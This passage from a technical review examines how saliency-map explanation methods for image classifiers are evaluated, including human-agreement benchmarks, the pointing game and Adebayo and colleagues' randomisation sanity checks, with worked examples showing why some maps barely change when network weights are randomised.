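On these figures, the older networks depended mainly on local shape, not texture. This corrects Geirhos and colleagues, but accuracy still doesn't show that a model uses human features. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture and similar accuracy on the original photographs, yet one keeps more than twice as much of its accuracy as the other when the pieces are shuffled. The comparison is imperfect, because a ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, and some modern training methods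 distort images in ways that resemble the test.

CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, came very close to people in every condition. Some accurate networks may therefore be fairly human-like, although two classifiers can lose the same amount of accuracy while using different features. The features a network uses also depend on the kind of images it was trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that networks depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite pictures.

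A network can use patterns in an image that people cannot see. In an adversarial attack, someone changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to see so that a network misclassifies it. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, did the reverse, altering ImageNet photographs so that an untrained VGG-16 network with random weights would classify them correctly. The altered photographs look the same to a person, but the network's accuracy rose from 0.102% to 99.956%. A trained VGG-16 achieved 72.230% on the unaltered photographs.

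This case is artificial, because the procedure used the network itself to encode the answers in the pixels. It does not measure how often trained networks rely on such patterns, but it shows that a network can reach near-perfect accuracy using features that no annotator could outline.

### Agreement across many networks

If accuracy led to human-like features, more accurate networks should agree more with people. Fel and colleagues tested this by comparing the gradient maps of 84 networks with the ClickMe maps. They divided each correlation by 0.66, the agreement between the two halves of the players, so a score of 100% means a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

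DenseNet121 had the highest agreement with people, at only 38%, and agreement fell among networks more accurate than that one. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but its agreement was 22%, about the same as that of a network with 63% accuracy. Only 42 of the networks agreed with people better than a single fixed map, the average of the ClickMe maps.

These results have the same ambiguity as a localisation benchmark. ConvNeXt may use unusual features, or its gradient may describe its features poorly. A second experiment by Fel and colleagues avoids the problem because it needs no saliency map of the network. They showed 199 people and the networks pictures in which only some of the most important pixels, as chosen by players of a similar game, were visible against a background of noise. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. Fel and colleagues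 compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. Again, the more accurate networks tended to resemble people less. The noisy background is unfamiliar to the networks and may explain part of the difference, but this weakness is unrelated to the one in the first experiment.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. Agreement with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy until a network captured about half of the variation in the maps, then dropped sharply. They too used gradients, but found a similar reversal in recordings from neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. More accurate networks predicted these recordings better up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and worse beyond that. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports a related trade-off among vision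 transformers, the design behind many current image models. Larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation all reduced the match with human perception.

These findings are difficult to reconcile fully with those of Burgert and colleagues, who found that modern networks were the more human-like ones. The studies measure different things. A network could cope with shuffled pieces as well as a person does, yet give weight to different parts of an intact photograph than a person would. None of the studies supports treating accuracy as a sign of human-like features.

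Networks can be trained to be more like people. Fel and colleagues trained a vision transformer to match the ClickMe maps as well as the correct labels, which raised its agreement from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. It also behaved more like people on partly visible pictures. The training had not targeted this, so the change went beyond its gradient maps. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) fine-tuned the attention of another vision transformer on records of where people look, and its attention moved closer to theirs. The same procedure made a ResNet-50 both less accurate and less like people. Accurate networks can therefore have human-like features, but accuracy does not guarantee them. All of these studies concern networks that classify or encode images, and the results may not carry over to the much larger multimodal models of 2026.

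### One hundred horses

Suppose a model correctly labels 100 photographs of horses. It uses the horse in 80 of them. In the other 20, which have a watermark in the corner, it uses the watermark. An annotator has drawn a box around every horse, and researchers score the maps with the pointing game.

A perfectly faithful method marks the horse in 80 photographs and the watermark in 20, so it scores 80%. A method that ignores the model and always marks the central object scores 100% if the horse is the central object in every photograph. The second method scores higher because it wrongly marks the horse in the 20 photographs where the model used the watermark.

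More generally, let u be the share of photographs in which the model uses the horse. Let h be the share of those photographs in which the map marks the horse, and m the share of the remaining photographs in which the map marks the horse anyway. Then

score = u × h + (1 − u) × m.

A perfectly faithful method has h = 1 and m = 0, so its score is u, a property of the model. The term (1 − u) × m comes entirely from wrong maps that count as hits. The benchmark reports only the total, and very different combinations of u, h and m can produce the same total. In the table below, a wrong map always marks the watermark instead of the horse, or the reverse.

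| Photographs in which the model uses the horse | What the method does | Score (%) | Correct maps (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | Marks what the model used | 80 | 100 |
| 80 | Always marks the central object | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | Misses the horse 20 times | 80 | 80 |
| 60 | Marks the horse 80% of the time, whatever the model used | 80 | 56 |

Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 when discussing tests that measure how much of a map's total score lies inside a box. Such tests cannot distinguish a bad saliency method from a model that uses context outside the box. Müller and colleagues add that the people who made the human maps may be wrong about which areas matter.

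Lapuschkin and colleagues used bounding boxes to test the classifier rather than the saliency method. For each photograph, they divided the average positive relevance of pixels outside the box by the average inside it, and took a high ratio as a sign that the classifier relied on the background. Someone running a localisation benchmark would blame the saliency method for the same ratio. Either conclusion requires assuming that the other component works properly. Lapuschkin and colleagues at least had their edited photographs to support that assumption.

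Wang and Wang produced an extreme case with a real model, a linear classifier of handwritten digits. In a linear model, each pixel's contribution to the score is its weight times its value, so these products form an exact map. They changed the top left pixel's weights so that it contributed the most to every digit's score and raised all the scores by the same amount. The classifier's answers therefore did not change, and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the exact map's score in the pointing game fell from 100% to 0%.

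One could reply that this pixel doesn't affect which digit the model predicts, so a map explaining that choice should leave it dark. The PASCAL watermark is the more convincing example, because adding or removing it changed the classifier's answer.

### The case for leaving people out

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded in 2020 that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanations. A person would already have to understand the model to recognise a faithful explanation, and so would not need one. Judgements from people who do not understand the model measure plausibility.

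They also object to tests that rely on correct labels supplied by people. An explanation method should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and correct labels bring in assumptions about what the model ought to do. Suppose a network mistakes a horse for a cow. The pointing game still scores the map for "horse" against the horse's outline, although a developer would want to know what made the network output "cow".

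Their objection extends to tests of how well people perform with explanations. They imagine a text classifier that comes with maps of its input, which highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the first kind of map more convincing and so trust the classifier at the right times. Their decisions would improve, even though the maps contain no information about how the classifier works.

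The argument is strong against benchmarks that use outlines or ratings from people who know nothing about the model. It is weaker when the judges have another source of information about the model, as the workers did in the SHAP study and the researchers did in the husky study.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not think faithfulness is enough, either. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) examines models like the beer-review system of Lei and colleagues, in which one part selects words and another predicts from those words alone. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation, since the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could predict the answer itself and encode it in its selection, for example by choosing words near the beginning for a positive review and near the end for a negative one.

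Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible by training a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. With the system of Lei and colleagues on film reviews, the classifier reached 69.11% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The design allows the predictor to use the positions, though this result does not prove that it did. Readers would naturally take the selected words as the reasons for the prediction, and they could be wrong even though the list of words was correct.

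### When agreement is informative

The best defence of human-judgement benchmarks is that they work when we know from another source that the model uses the annotated region. Wang and Wang argue that if a model uses the features people expect, faithful maps score well and unfaithful ones score badly. If it uses other features, faithful maps score badly and unfaithful ones score unpredictably.

In the horse example, we know that the model always uses the horse, so u = 1 and the formula reduces to score = h, the share of maps that mark the right place. A benchmark can be useful even when u is lower, as long as u is known. A faithful method scores exactly u, so the share of wrong maps is at least the gap between a method's score and u. If a method scores 100% when u is 80%, at least 20% of its maps are wrong.

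Lapuschkin and colleagues got some of this knowledge by editing photographs, and Lei and colleagues got some through their choice of reviews. Other researchers build datasets in which they already know the useful feature. Box benchmarks on ordinary photographs usually include no such check.

A defender could answer that u is probably high for a good network. The deep network in the PASCAL comparison did rely mostly on the objects, and Müller and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which maps of people's eye movements described a network's behaviour better than four saliency methods did. So it is reasonable to be suspicious of a method whose maps almost never overlap the object. Small differences in score are harder to interpret, because if u is 95%, a method that scores 97% is worse than a perfectly faithful one that scores 95%.

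Even when u is exactly 1, a high score does not show that a method responds to the model. The method that always marks the central object would score 100%, and all its maps would be correct, even though it never used the network. Exposing it requires a second model that classifies the same photographs by different means, as the Fisher vector classifier did with the PASCAL horses. A method that gives the same maps for both models must be wrong about at least one of them.

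## 2018: the randomisation tests

Comparing two saliency maps can expose a fault in the method that produced them, even if nobody knows what either map should look like. In 2017, two groups made such comparisons by altering images in ways that left a network's predictions the same and checking whether the explanations also stayed the same. For many methods, the explanations changed. A year later, Adebayo and colleagues reversed the experiment by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its explanations changed.

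### Maps that change when the prediction does not

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, studied a common step in preparing images, which is to add a constant to the pixel values. A unit in a network's first layer multiplies the pixels x by its weights w and adds a fixed number b, its bias. If every image changes from x to x + m, a new bias of b − w·m cancels the shift:

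w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the adjusted network produces the same scores and gradients for each shifted image as the original network did for the unshifted one. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

The two-weight model f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ shows how a method can violate it. At (1, 2), the output is −1 and gradient times input gives (3, −4). Subtracting 1 from both inputs moves the point to (0, 1), and adding 1 to the model's output keeps it at −1. The gradient is still (3, −2), but gradient times input now gives (0, −2).

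Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. When they shifted the pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same, while those from gradient times input and LRP changed. The maps from integrated gradients changed when the baseline was an image of zeros, but not when it was a black image, because the pixel value for black shifted too.

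But a black baseline does not protect against every shift. Kindermans and colleagues also used a hand-drawn cat as the shift m, faint enough that the digit remained visible. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline then produced maps that showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

Only someone who controls how the images are prepared could put the cat in the map, and a person looking at the map would notice it. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar manipulation of audio or text would be harder to spot. The plain shift does not necessarily make the explanation wrong, because gradient times input measures each value's contribution relative to zero, and the shift changes what zero stands for. It is still a practical problem for a developer who rescales the pixels for convenience and gets a new explanation without having changed any prediction.

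Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed the images by amounts too small to notice. They searched for the change that made the new map as different as possible from the old one, without moving any pixel value by more than a set limit or changing the predicted class. The search took 300 small steps, each in the direction that increased the difference between the maps. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the highlights towards a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the second version moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the picture correctly.

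Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs, using the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. All three methods were vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. They also tested random noise by moving each pixel value up or down by 8 at random. On average, the old and new maps shared less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, but they looked more alike than that figure suggests because their overall shape did not change much.

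Ghorbani and colleagues caution that the saliency methods may not be at fault. If the network's function curves sharply, an image and its altered copy can look the same to a person but have very different gradients, which the maps accurately record. A fragile map is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a low score on a localisation benchmark, since either the method or the network may be responsible.

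Neither experiment would detect a method that ignores the network, so stability is desirable only if the method also responds to the model. A program that traces outlines in the photograph, for example, would give the same map after a uniform shift in brightness and almost the same map after changes too small to see.

### Why an unchanged map is a reason to reject a method

Julius Adebayo and Been Kim had both worked on the shift experiments with Kindermans. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues start from the observation that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. An invariance can be harmless or disqualifying, depending on what someone wants to use the method for. Their argument runs as follows:

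1. A task, such as finding faults in a trained model, depends on some property of the model or its data.
2. A transformation destroys that property.
3. The method's maps are the same before and after the transformation.
4. The maps therefore carry no information about the property, and the method cannot help with the task.

Let E(x, θ) be the map that a method gives for image x and a network with weights θ. If E(x, θ) = E(x, θ′) for trained weights θ and random weights θ′, nobody can tell from the map which network produced it. The map therefore can't help a developer find something the network has wrongly learned, because it would look the same if the network had learned nothing.

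Researchers can apply this reasoning without deciding where the highlights belong. To show that a method ignores a model, they need a second model for comparison, and randomising the weights produces one with almost no effort.

Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this argument. The model randomisation test replaces the learned weights with random values, and the data randomisation test shuffles the image labels before training.

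### The model randomisation test

The main form of the test is a cascade from the top of the network to the bottom:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Leave the top layer random, randomise the next layer down as well, and compute another map.
4. Continue until no learned weights remain.
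5. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The largest network that Adebayo and colleagues put through the full cascade was Inception v3, whose layers are arranged in blocks. They randomised it one block at a time, in 17 stages, replacing the biases and normalisation settings along with the weights. They drew the random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero with its tails cut off, and got the same results with numbers drawn evenly from a range.

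The network's predictions are worthless from the first stage, because a random top layer combines the features from below meaninglessly. The lower layers keep their learned weights until the cascade reaches them, so successive stages show how much a map changes as fewer of those weights remain.

A second form of the test randomised each layer in turn while leaving all the others as trained. The cascade cannot isolate the effect of a lower layer, because every layer above it has already been randomised. Randomising one layer at a time shows which layers a saliency map depends on.

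The plain gradient of a linear model must pass, because it is the list of the model's weights. A deep network's maps are not guaranteed to pass, and we can only find out by experiment how much they will change.

### The data randomisation test

A network with random weights is an extreme comparison, since nobody would try to explain one in practice. The data randomisation test uses a network that has been through training but has learned nothing useful about the task:

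1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 2. Leave the images themselves alone.
2. Train a network of the same design on the shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of them right.
3. Compute maps for a set of test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels.
4. Measure how similar the two maps of each image are.

Shuffled labels have no pattern to discover, so the network can reach 95% only by memorising individual images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the test's purpose with CT scans. If the explanations stayed the same when diagnoses were assigned at random, they could not have revealed anything about the connection between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

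An unchanged map after shuffling the labels is weaker evidence against a method than an unchanged map after randomising all the weights. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorise that image. The stroke of a 7 is useful for recognising sevens, but also for remembering that this particular 7 has the label 2. A faithful method could then give similar maps for the networks trained on true and shuffled labels, though the reviewer reasonably still expected some difference.

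### Networks and datasets

The experiments covered networks of very different sizes. MNIST consists of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format. A multilayer perceptron is a network without convolutional filters, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below.

| Network | Data | Accuracy on test images | Tests |
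| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet photographs | 93.9% (top five guesses) | Model randomisation |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST, Fashion MNIST | 99.2% on MNIST | Both |
| Multilayer perceptron | MNIST, Fashion MNIST | 98.7% on MNIST | Both |
| Inception v4 | X-rays of children's bones | – | Complete randomisation only |

The data randomisation results therefore come only from small images with plain backgrounds. Most of each MNIST picture is black, so there is little for a map to highlight other than the digit.

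### Measuring how similar two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues looked at the maps and also compared them with four numerical measures.

The **Spearman rank correlation** compares two maps by ranking the pixels of each by score and correlating the rankings. The tests used two versions because the scores in most maps have signs. A positive score means that the pixel raises the class score, and a negative score means that the pixel lowers it. The signed version ranks the scores as they are. The absolute version drops the minus signs before ranking, so it compares only how strongly each pixel stands out.

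Using absolute rather than signed values can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a map gives four pixels the scores (4, −3, 2, −1), and after randomisation the scores are (4, 3, −2, −1). The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. But the second and third pixels have switched between evidence for the class and evidence against it, and the rank correlation of the signed scores is only 0.2. A display that shows absolute values as brightness would look the same both times.

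The other two measures come from image processing, and Adebayo and colleagues used them only on ImageNet. **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, moves a small window across both maps and compares brightness, contrast and pattern at each position. The **histogram of gradients** divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, counts the edge directions in each cell, and correlates the counts between the maps. Both measures are closer to what a viewer would notice than a ranking of single pixels is, although Adebayo and colleagues concede that measuring human visual perception is an unsolved problem.

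To check the scale, they compared saliency maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures came out within 0.005 of zero. Comparisons between two noise images also scored close to zero, with a highest value of 0.078. Two pictures therefore do not automatically get a high score. The check does not show what score to expect from two reliable saliency maps of different networks for the same photograph. Such maps might share some structure because they share the photograph, so how much similarity is suspicious remains a matter of judgement.

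### Results for each method

The table gives the results for the main methods. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing, so the last column reflects their reading of the pictures and the measures together.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels | Their conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Passes |
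| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positively | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | – | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Looks similar, but signs change | Looks similar, but signs change | Depends on the measure |

The most striking result was for guided backpropagation, whose maps did not change on any network or dataset, no matter how far down the cascade went. Randomising single layers also made almost no difference. Adebayo and colleagues then applied the method to an X-ray, using an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from their bones. The maps from the trained network and a copy with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. They compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical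 program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

The failure of Guided Grad-CAM is harder to assess. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, so if randomisation changes only the Grad-CAM map, the product should still change, at least where that map falls to zero. A NIPS reviewer suspected a mistake because the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to those of guided backpropagation, even in a corner where the Grad-CAM map was zero. The published paper still reports no change for Guided Grad-CAM, but that result deserves less confidence than the one for guided backpropagation alone.

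Grad-CAM did not pass on every measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed high during the cascade, as it did for the two methods that failed, so Grad-CAM would have been grouped with them if SSIM had been the only measure. Its maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlights move.

The similarity measures disagreed most on integrated gradients and gradient times input. In the maps for an image of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram measure all reflected this resemblance to the original maps, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still highlighted roughly the same regions, but whether they marked a pixel as counting for or against the class had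 become random.

This split was measured in a dispute over an earlier version of the work, the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In it, Adebayo, Gilmer and two colleagues used 200 images per dataset and measured only the absolute correlation. They concluded in general terms that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note that examined integrated gradients on 50 MNIST digits. The correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomised network was nearly 1.0 with absolute values and 0.0 with signed values. When they kept absolute values but left out the black background pixels, which integrated gradients scores as zero for any network, the correlation was about 0.4.

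The full paper added the signed correlation and narrowed the claim to particular methods. Its signed results also complicate the contrast between the gradient, which passes, and integrated gradients, which does not clearly pass. On Inception v3, the signed correlations of the gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input are the same, and all fall to zero. Integrated gradients and gradient times input do worse than the gradient only on measures that ignore signs or capture visual structure. Which measure matters depends on how people use the map, because the signed scores of a randomised network are unrelated to those of the trained one, but a picture of their absolute values may look unchanged.

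### What a failure and a pass establish

A method that fails a randomisation test is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the information the test destroyed. If its maps stay the same when all the learned weights are randomised, they cannot help anyone debug those weights. The maps may still depend on the architecture, the arrangement of layers and filters that exists before training, and Adebayo and colleagues allow that they could be useful where knowing the architecture is enough. In their conference slides, they also note that some of the methods had proved useful to people and that nobody had yet explained why.

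The conclusion depends on the experiment being sound. Later researchers have challenged its soundness, including Yona and Greenfeld (2021), who argue that the chosen tasks confound the results.

Passing the tests establishes much less than failing them. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and return the noise as its map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture, so the program would pass both tests even though its maps were useless. A method can also respond strongly to the weights and still credit the wrong pixels. One NIPS reviewer wrote that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones, and that optimising for them would not take the field much further. Adebayo said in a later talk that the checks show only whether a method is invariant.

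The same method can pass one check and fail another. Guided backpropagation satisfied the input invariance of Kindermans and colleagues, because its maps depend on the weights and on which units are active, and the input shift changed neither. It then failed the test that randomised the weights. Gradient times input violated input invariance, but its signed scores responded immediately to randomisation. Each test covers one kind of change, so a developer has to decide which kinds matter for the job. Consistent with this, Adebayo and colleagues hope their work will be a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

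### What the tests mean for human judgement

The X-ray comparison shows the problem with judging maps by their appearance. A radiologist who found the highlights in the guided backpropagation map sensible would have had the same reason to approve of the map from the random network, which could not estimate anyone's age. The approval would reflect the radiologist's knowledge of bones and the visible structure of the X-ray, and would not be evidence about the model.

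Localisation benchmarks have the same problem. Suppose that guided backpropagation scores 90% in the pointing game on photographs of horses, with a network that recognises horses well. If its maps stay the same after randomisation, it will score 90% again, even though the randomised network cannot recognise horses. Adebayo and colleagues did not run this comparison, but the result follows from unchanged maps, because the highest-scoring pixel and the annotators' outlines stay in the same places. A score that does not depend on the network's training cannot be evidence that the maps explain what the network learned.

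Both of the failing methods had done well in earlier evaluations. In the trust study in *Grad-CAM*, workers who saw Guided Grad-CAM maps rated VGG-16 above AlexNet. This result does not establish that the maps depend on the learned weights. The two networks have different architectures, so even a map that ignored the weights could look different for each. To rule this out, the study would have needed to compare a trained VGG-16 with a randomised one.

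At least one visual evaluation had already exposed the weakness, since guided backpropagation looked poor in the *SmoothGrad* paper's test of discriminativity. The randomisation tests also rely partly on visual judgement, because Adebayo and colleagues print rows of maps, from the trained network to the fully random one, for readers to compare. People can see that two maps are the same, but they need maps from different networks to see whether a method's output depends on the network. The evaluations of the 2010s usually showed them a single map, or maps from competing methods for one trained network.

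Adebayo and colleagues recruited no raters, so their evidence about human perception is indirect. Their claim that an analyst could mistake the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones rests on their own impression of the pictures. A rating study with trained and randomised networks would measure how often people make this mistake. Guided backpropagation hardly needs such a study, because its maps for the two kinds of network are virtually the same and no rater could reliably tell them apart.

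Human-judgement benchmarks could make the missing comparison by scoring every method twice, once with the trained network and once with a randomised copy. The difference between the scores would show how much of the agreement with people depends on what the network learned. If there were no difference, the benchmark would have measured something other than the trained network. A large difference would not prove that the maps were faithful, because a network can rely on a watermark while a method that is sensitive to the network's weights, but inaccurate, highlights the horse.

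## Why some maps hardly change when the model is randomised

A saliency map depends on the network's weights and architecture, the image, and the method's own rules. Randomisation replaces only the weights, so anything that remains in the map must come from the other three. Research on the failures of 2018 has found three ways this happens. A convolutional layer can mark edges even with untrained weights, multiplying a map by the input adds the input's outline to it, and backward rules that discard negative signals tend to reconstruct the image.

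### A convolution can mark edges without training

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides one filter over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results, a step called sum-pooling. For a one-dimensional image, a filter with weights w₋₁, w₀ and w₁, and a bias b, the network computes

zᵢ = w₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁ + b, S(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(zᵢ)

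Let aᵢ be 1 if zᵢ is positive, so that the unit at position i is on, and 0 otherwise. The pixel xⱼ appears in only three of the sums, zⱼ₋₁, zⱼ and zⱼ₊₁, and each contributes to the gradient only if its unit is on:

∂S/∂xⱼ = aⱼ₋₁w₁ + aⱼw₀ + aⱼ₊₁w₋₁

For a given filter, the gradient at xⱼ depends only on which of three neighbouring units are on, or which of nine for a 3 by 3 filter on an ordinary image. The pixel's brightness does not appear in the formula. A uniform area has the same pattern of units throughout, so its gradient is the same throughout. At an edge the pattern usually changes, and the gradient changes with it.

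The example uses an image of five 0s followed by five 1s, the untrained filter (1, −2, 1) and a bias of 0.1. The table shows the positions around the step.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unit on (1) or off (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

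Away from the borders of the image, the gradient is zero except around the step. With another arbitrary filter, (0.5, 0.2, −0.4), the gradient is 0.3 in the flat areas and −0.2, −0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 at positions 4 to 7. Every number is different, but a viewer would again see a mark at the step. A filter whose weights and bias are all positive leaves no mark, because no unit ever switches off and the gradient is the same everywhere.

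It is less clear how far the result extends to deep networks, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may "perhaps" apply to stacked layers. The example depends on sum-pooling, which gives every unit the same influence on the output. If another layer multiplied each unit by its own random weight, the terms would no longer cancel in the flat areas and the gradient there would be noise. The plain gradient can therefore mark edges in this example and still pass the randomisation test on deep networks.

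Adebayo and colleagues compared several methods' maps for an Inception v3 network with the output of an edge detector on three photographs. Some pairs looked strikingly similar. By SSIM, the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were closest to the edge detector's output, and these were also the methods that hardly responded to randomisation. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps, those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

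An edge detector can highlight the parts of an object that seem relevant to its class, since features such as a bird's beak and wing have sharp outlines. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a person who treats these edges as an explanation risks confirmation bias. The viewer already believes that the beak identifies the bird, sees it highlighted, and counts this as evidence about the network. But the edge detector would highlight the beak whatever class the network predicted.

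### Multiplying by the input keeps its outline

The maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients kept the shape of the image after randomisation, but their signs became random. A four-pixel input, x = (0, 0, 1, 1), is enough to reproduce this. Suppose that randomising the network replaces the gradient with an unrelated one.

| | Gradient | Gradient times input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before randomisation | (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.4) | (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4) |
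| After randomisation | (−0.6, 0.2, −0.7, 0.3) | (0, 0, −0.7, 0.3) |

If we ignore the signs, both products rank the third pixel first, the fourth pixel second and the two black pixels joint last, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the order reverses and the correlation is −1. The absolute values of the gradients have a rank correlation of −0.4, so the agreement between the products comes entirely from the input.

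The signed correlation of −1 is a coincidence of these numbers. If the random gradient at each pixel is as likely to be positive as negative, every draw is as likely as the same draw with all its signs reversed, which gives the opposite correlation. The signed correlation therefore averages about zero over many draws. The absolute correlation can only be 1 or 0.78, because the two black pixels always tie for last place and only the order of the two white ones can vary. A handwritten digit on a black background has hundreds of black pixels instead of two, which explains the high absolute correlation that Sundararajan and Taly found on MNIST.

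Adebayo and colleagues tested the same idea on real images by multiplying the same input by two independent random vectors in place of gradients. The structure of the input dominated the products, especially for images with many zeros. The explanation also applies to DeepLIFT and the standard form of LRP, which reduce to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, if DeepLIFT's reference input is all zeros.

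For integrated gradients, a linear model f(x) = w·x shows the connection exactly. The gradient equals w at every point on the path from the baseline x′ to x, so

IG(x) = (x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ w dα = (x − x′) ⊙ w,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Adebayo and colleagues print (x − x′) ⊙ w/2 instead, because a stray α has slipped into their integral. The factor of one half should not be there, since the scores would then add up to only half of the change in the output and violate completeness. The slip does no harm to their argument, because halving every score leaves the rankings and the displayed picture as they were. If the weights are random, the gradient map of a linear model is white noise, while the integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the input.

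The method is correct to produce this noisy copy, because a black pixel in a linear model contributes nothing relative to a black baseline. But the outline of a digit in the map is not evidence that the network has learned the digit's shape.

### Backward passes that redraw the image

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, yet its maps look more like the photograph than those of most other methods. The backward pass gets its information about the photograph from the forward pass, which records which ReLU units were on and where the largest response was in each pooling neighbourhood.

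Two years before the randomisation tests, Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) separated this recorded information from the choice of what to explain. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the record fixed, and started the backward pass from three different signals: the most active unit of a layer, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass began deep in the network. This held for the DeconvNet, the gradient, and a combination of the two that uses guided backpropagation's ReLU rule. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the pictures depend mainly on the record and describe individual units poorly.

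They compared the record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves, each with a phase that sets its position and an amplitude that sets its strength. Scrambling the amplitudes while keeping the phases leaves the outlines in the image visible. The record likewise contains positions but not strengths. Recovering clear edges from it also required the extra ReLU on the backward pass, which sets negative signals to zero. Of the eight ways of reversing the network that they tried, only those with this step produced edges.

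Maps that depend little on the chosen class can still locate objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used their maps to initialise a standard segmentation algorithm on 4,276 ImageNet photographs, and measured how much the resulting outlines overlapped with those drawn by annotators. With AlexNet, the mean overlap was 57.1% for the gradient, 55.6% for the combined method, 48.3% for the DeconvNet and 46.3% for a blob that was the same for every photograph. The best earlier method, which was trained on far more annotation, reached 57.3%. Fewer than half of the 445 object categories were among those the network had been trained to classify, so the maps could locate objects for which it had no class.

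### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces its input in a certain kind of random network. The network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that gives the class scores. Consider one patch y of the image, a filter wᵢ, and the weight vᵢ that connects this filter's unit at y to the class score. The contributions of the patch to the gradient map and to the guided backpropagation map are

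gradient: Σᵢ vᵢ aᵢ wᵢ

guided backpropagation: Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) aᵢ wᵢ

where aᵢ is again 1 if the unit is on. A unit is on if its filter points roughly the same way as the patch, meaning that wᵢ·y is positive. The filters that are on therefore point in many directions, but all on the same side as y, and their average points along y itself.

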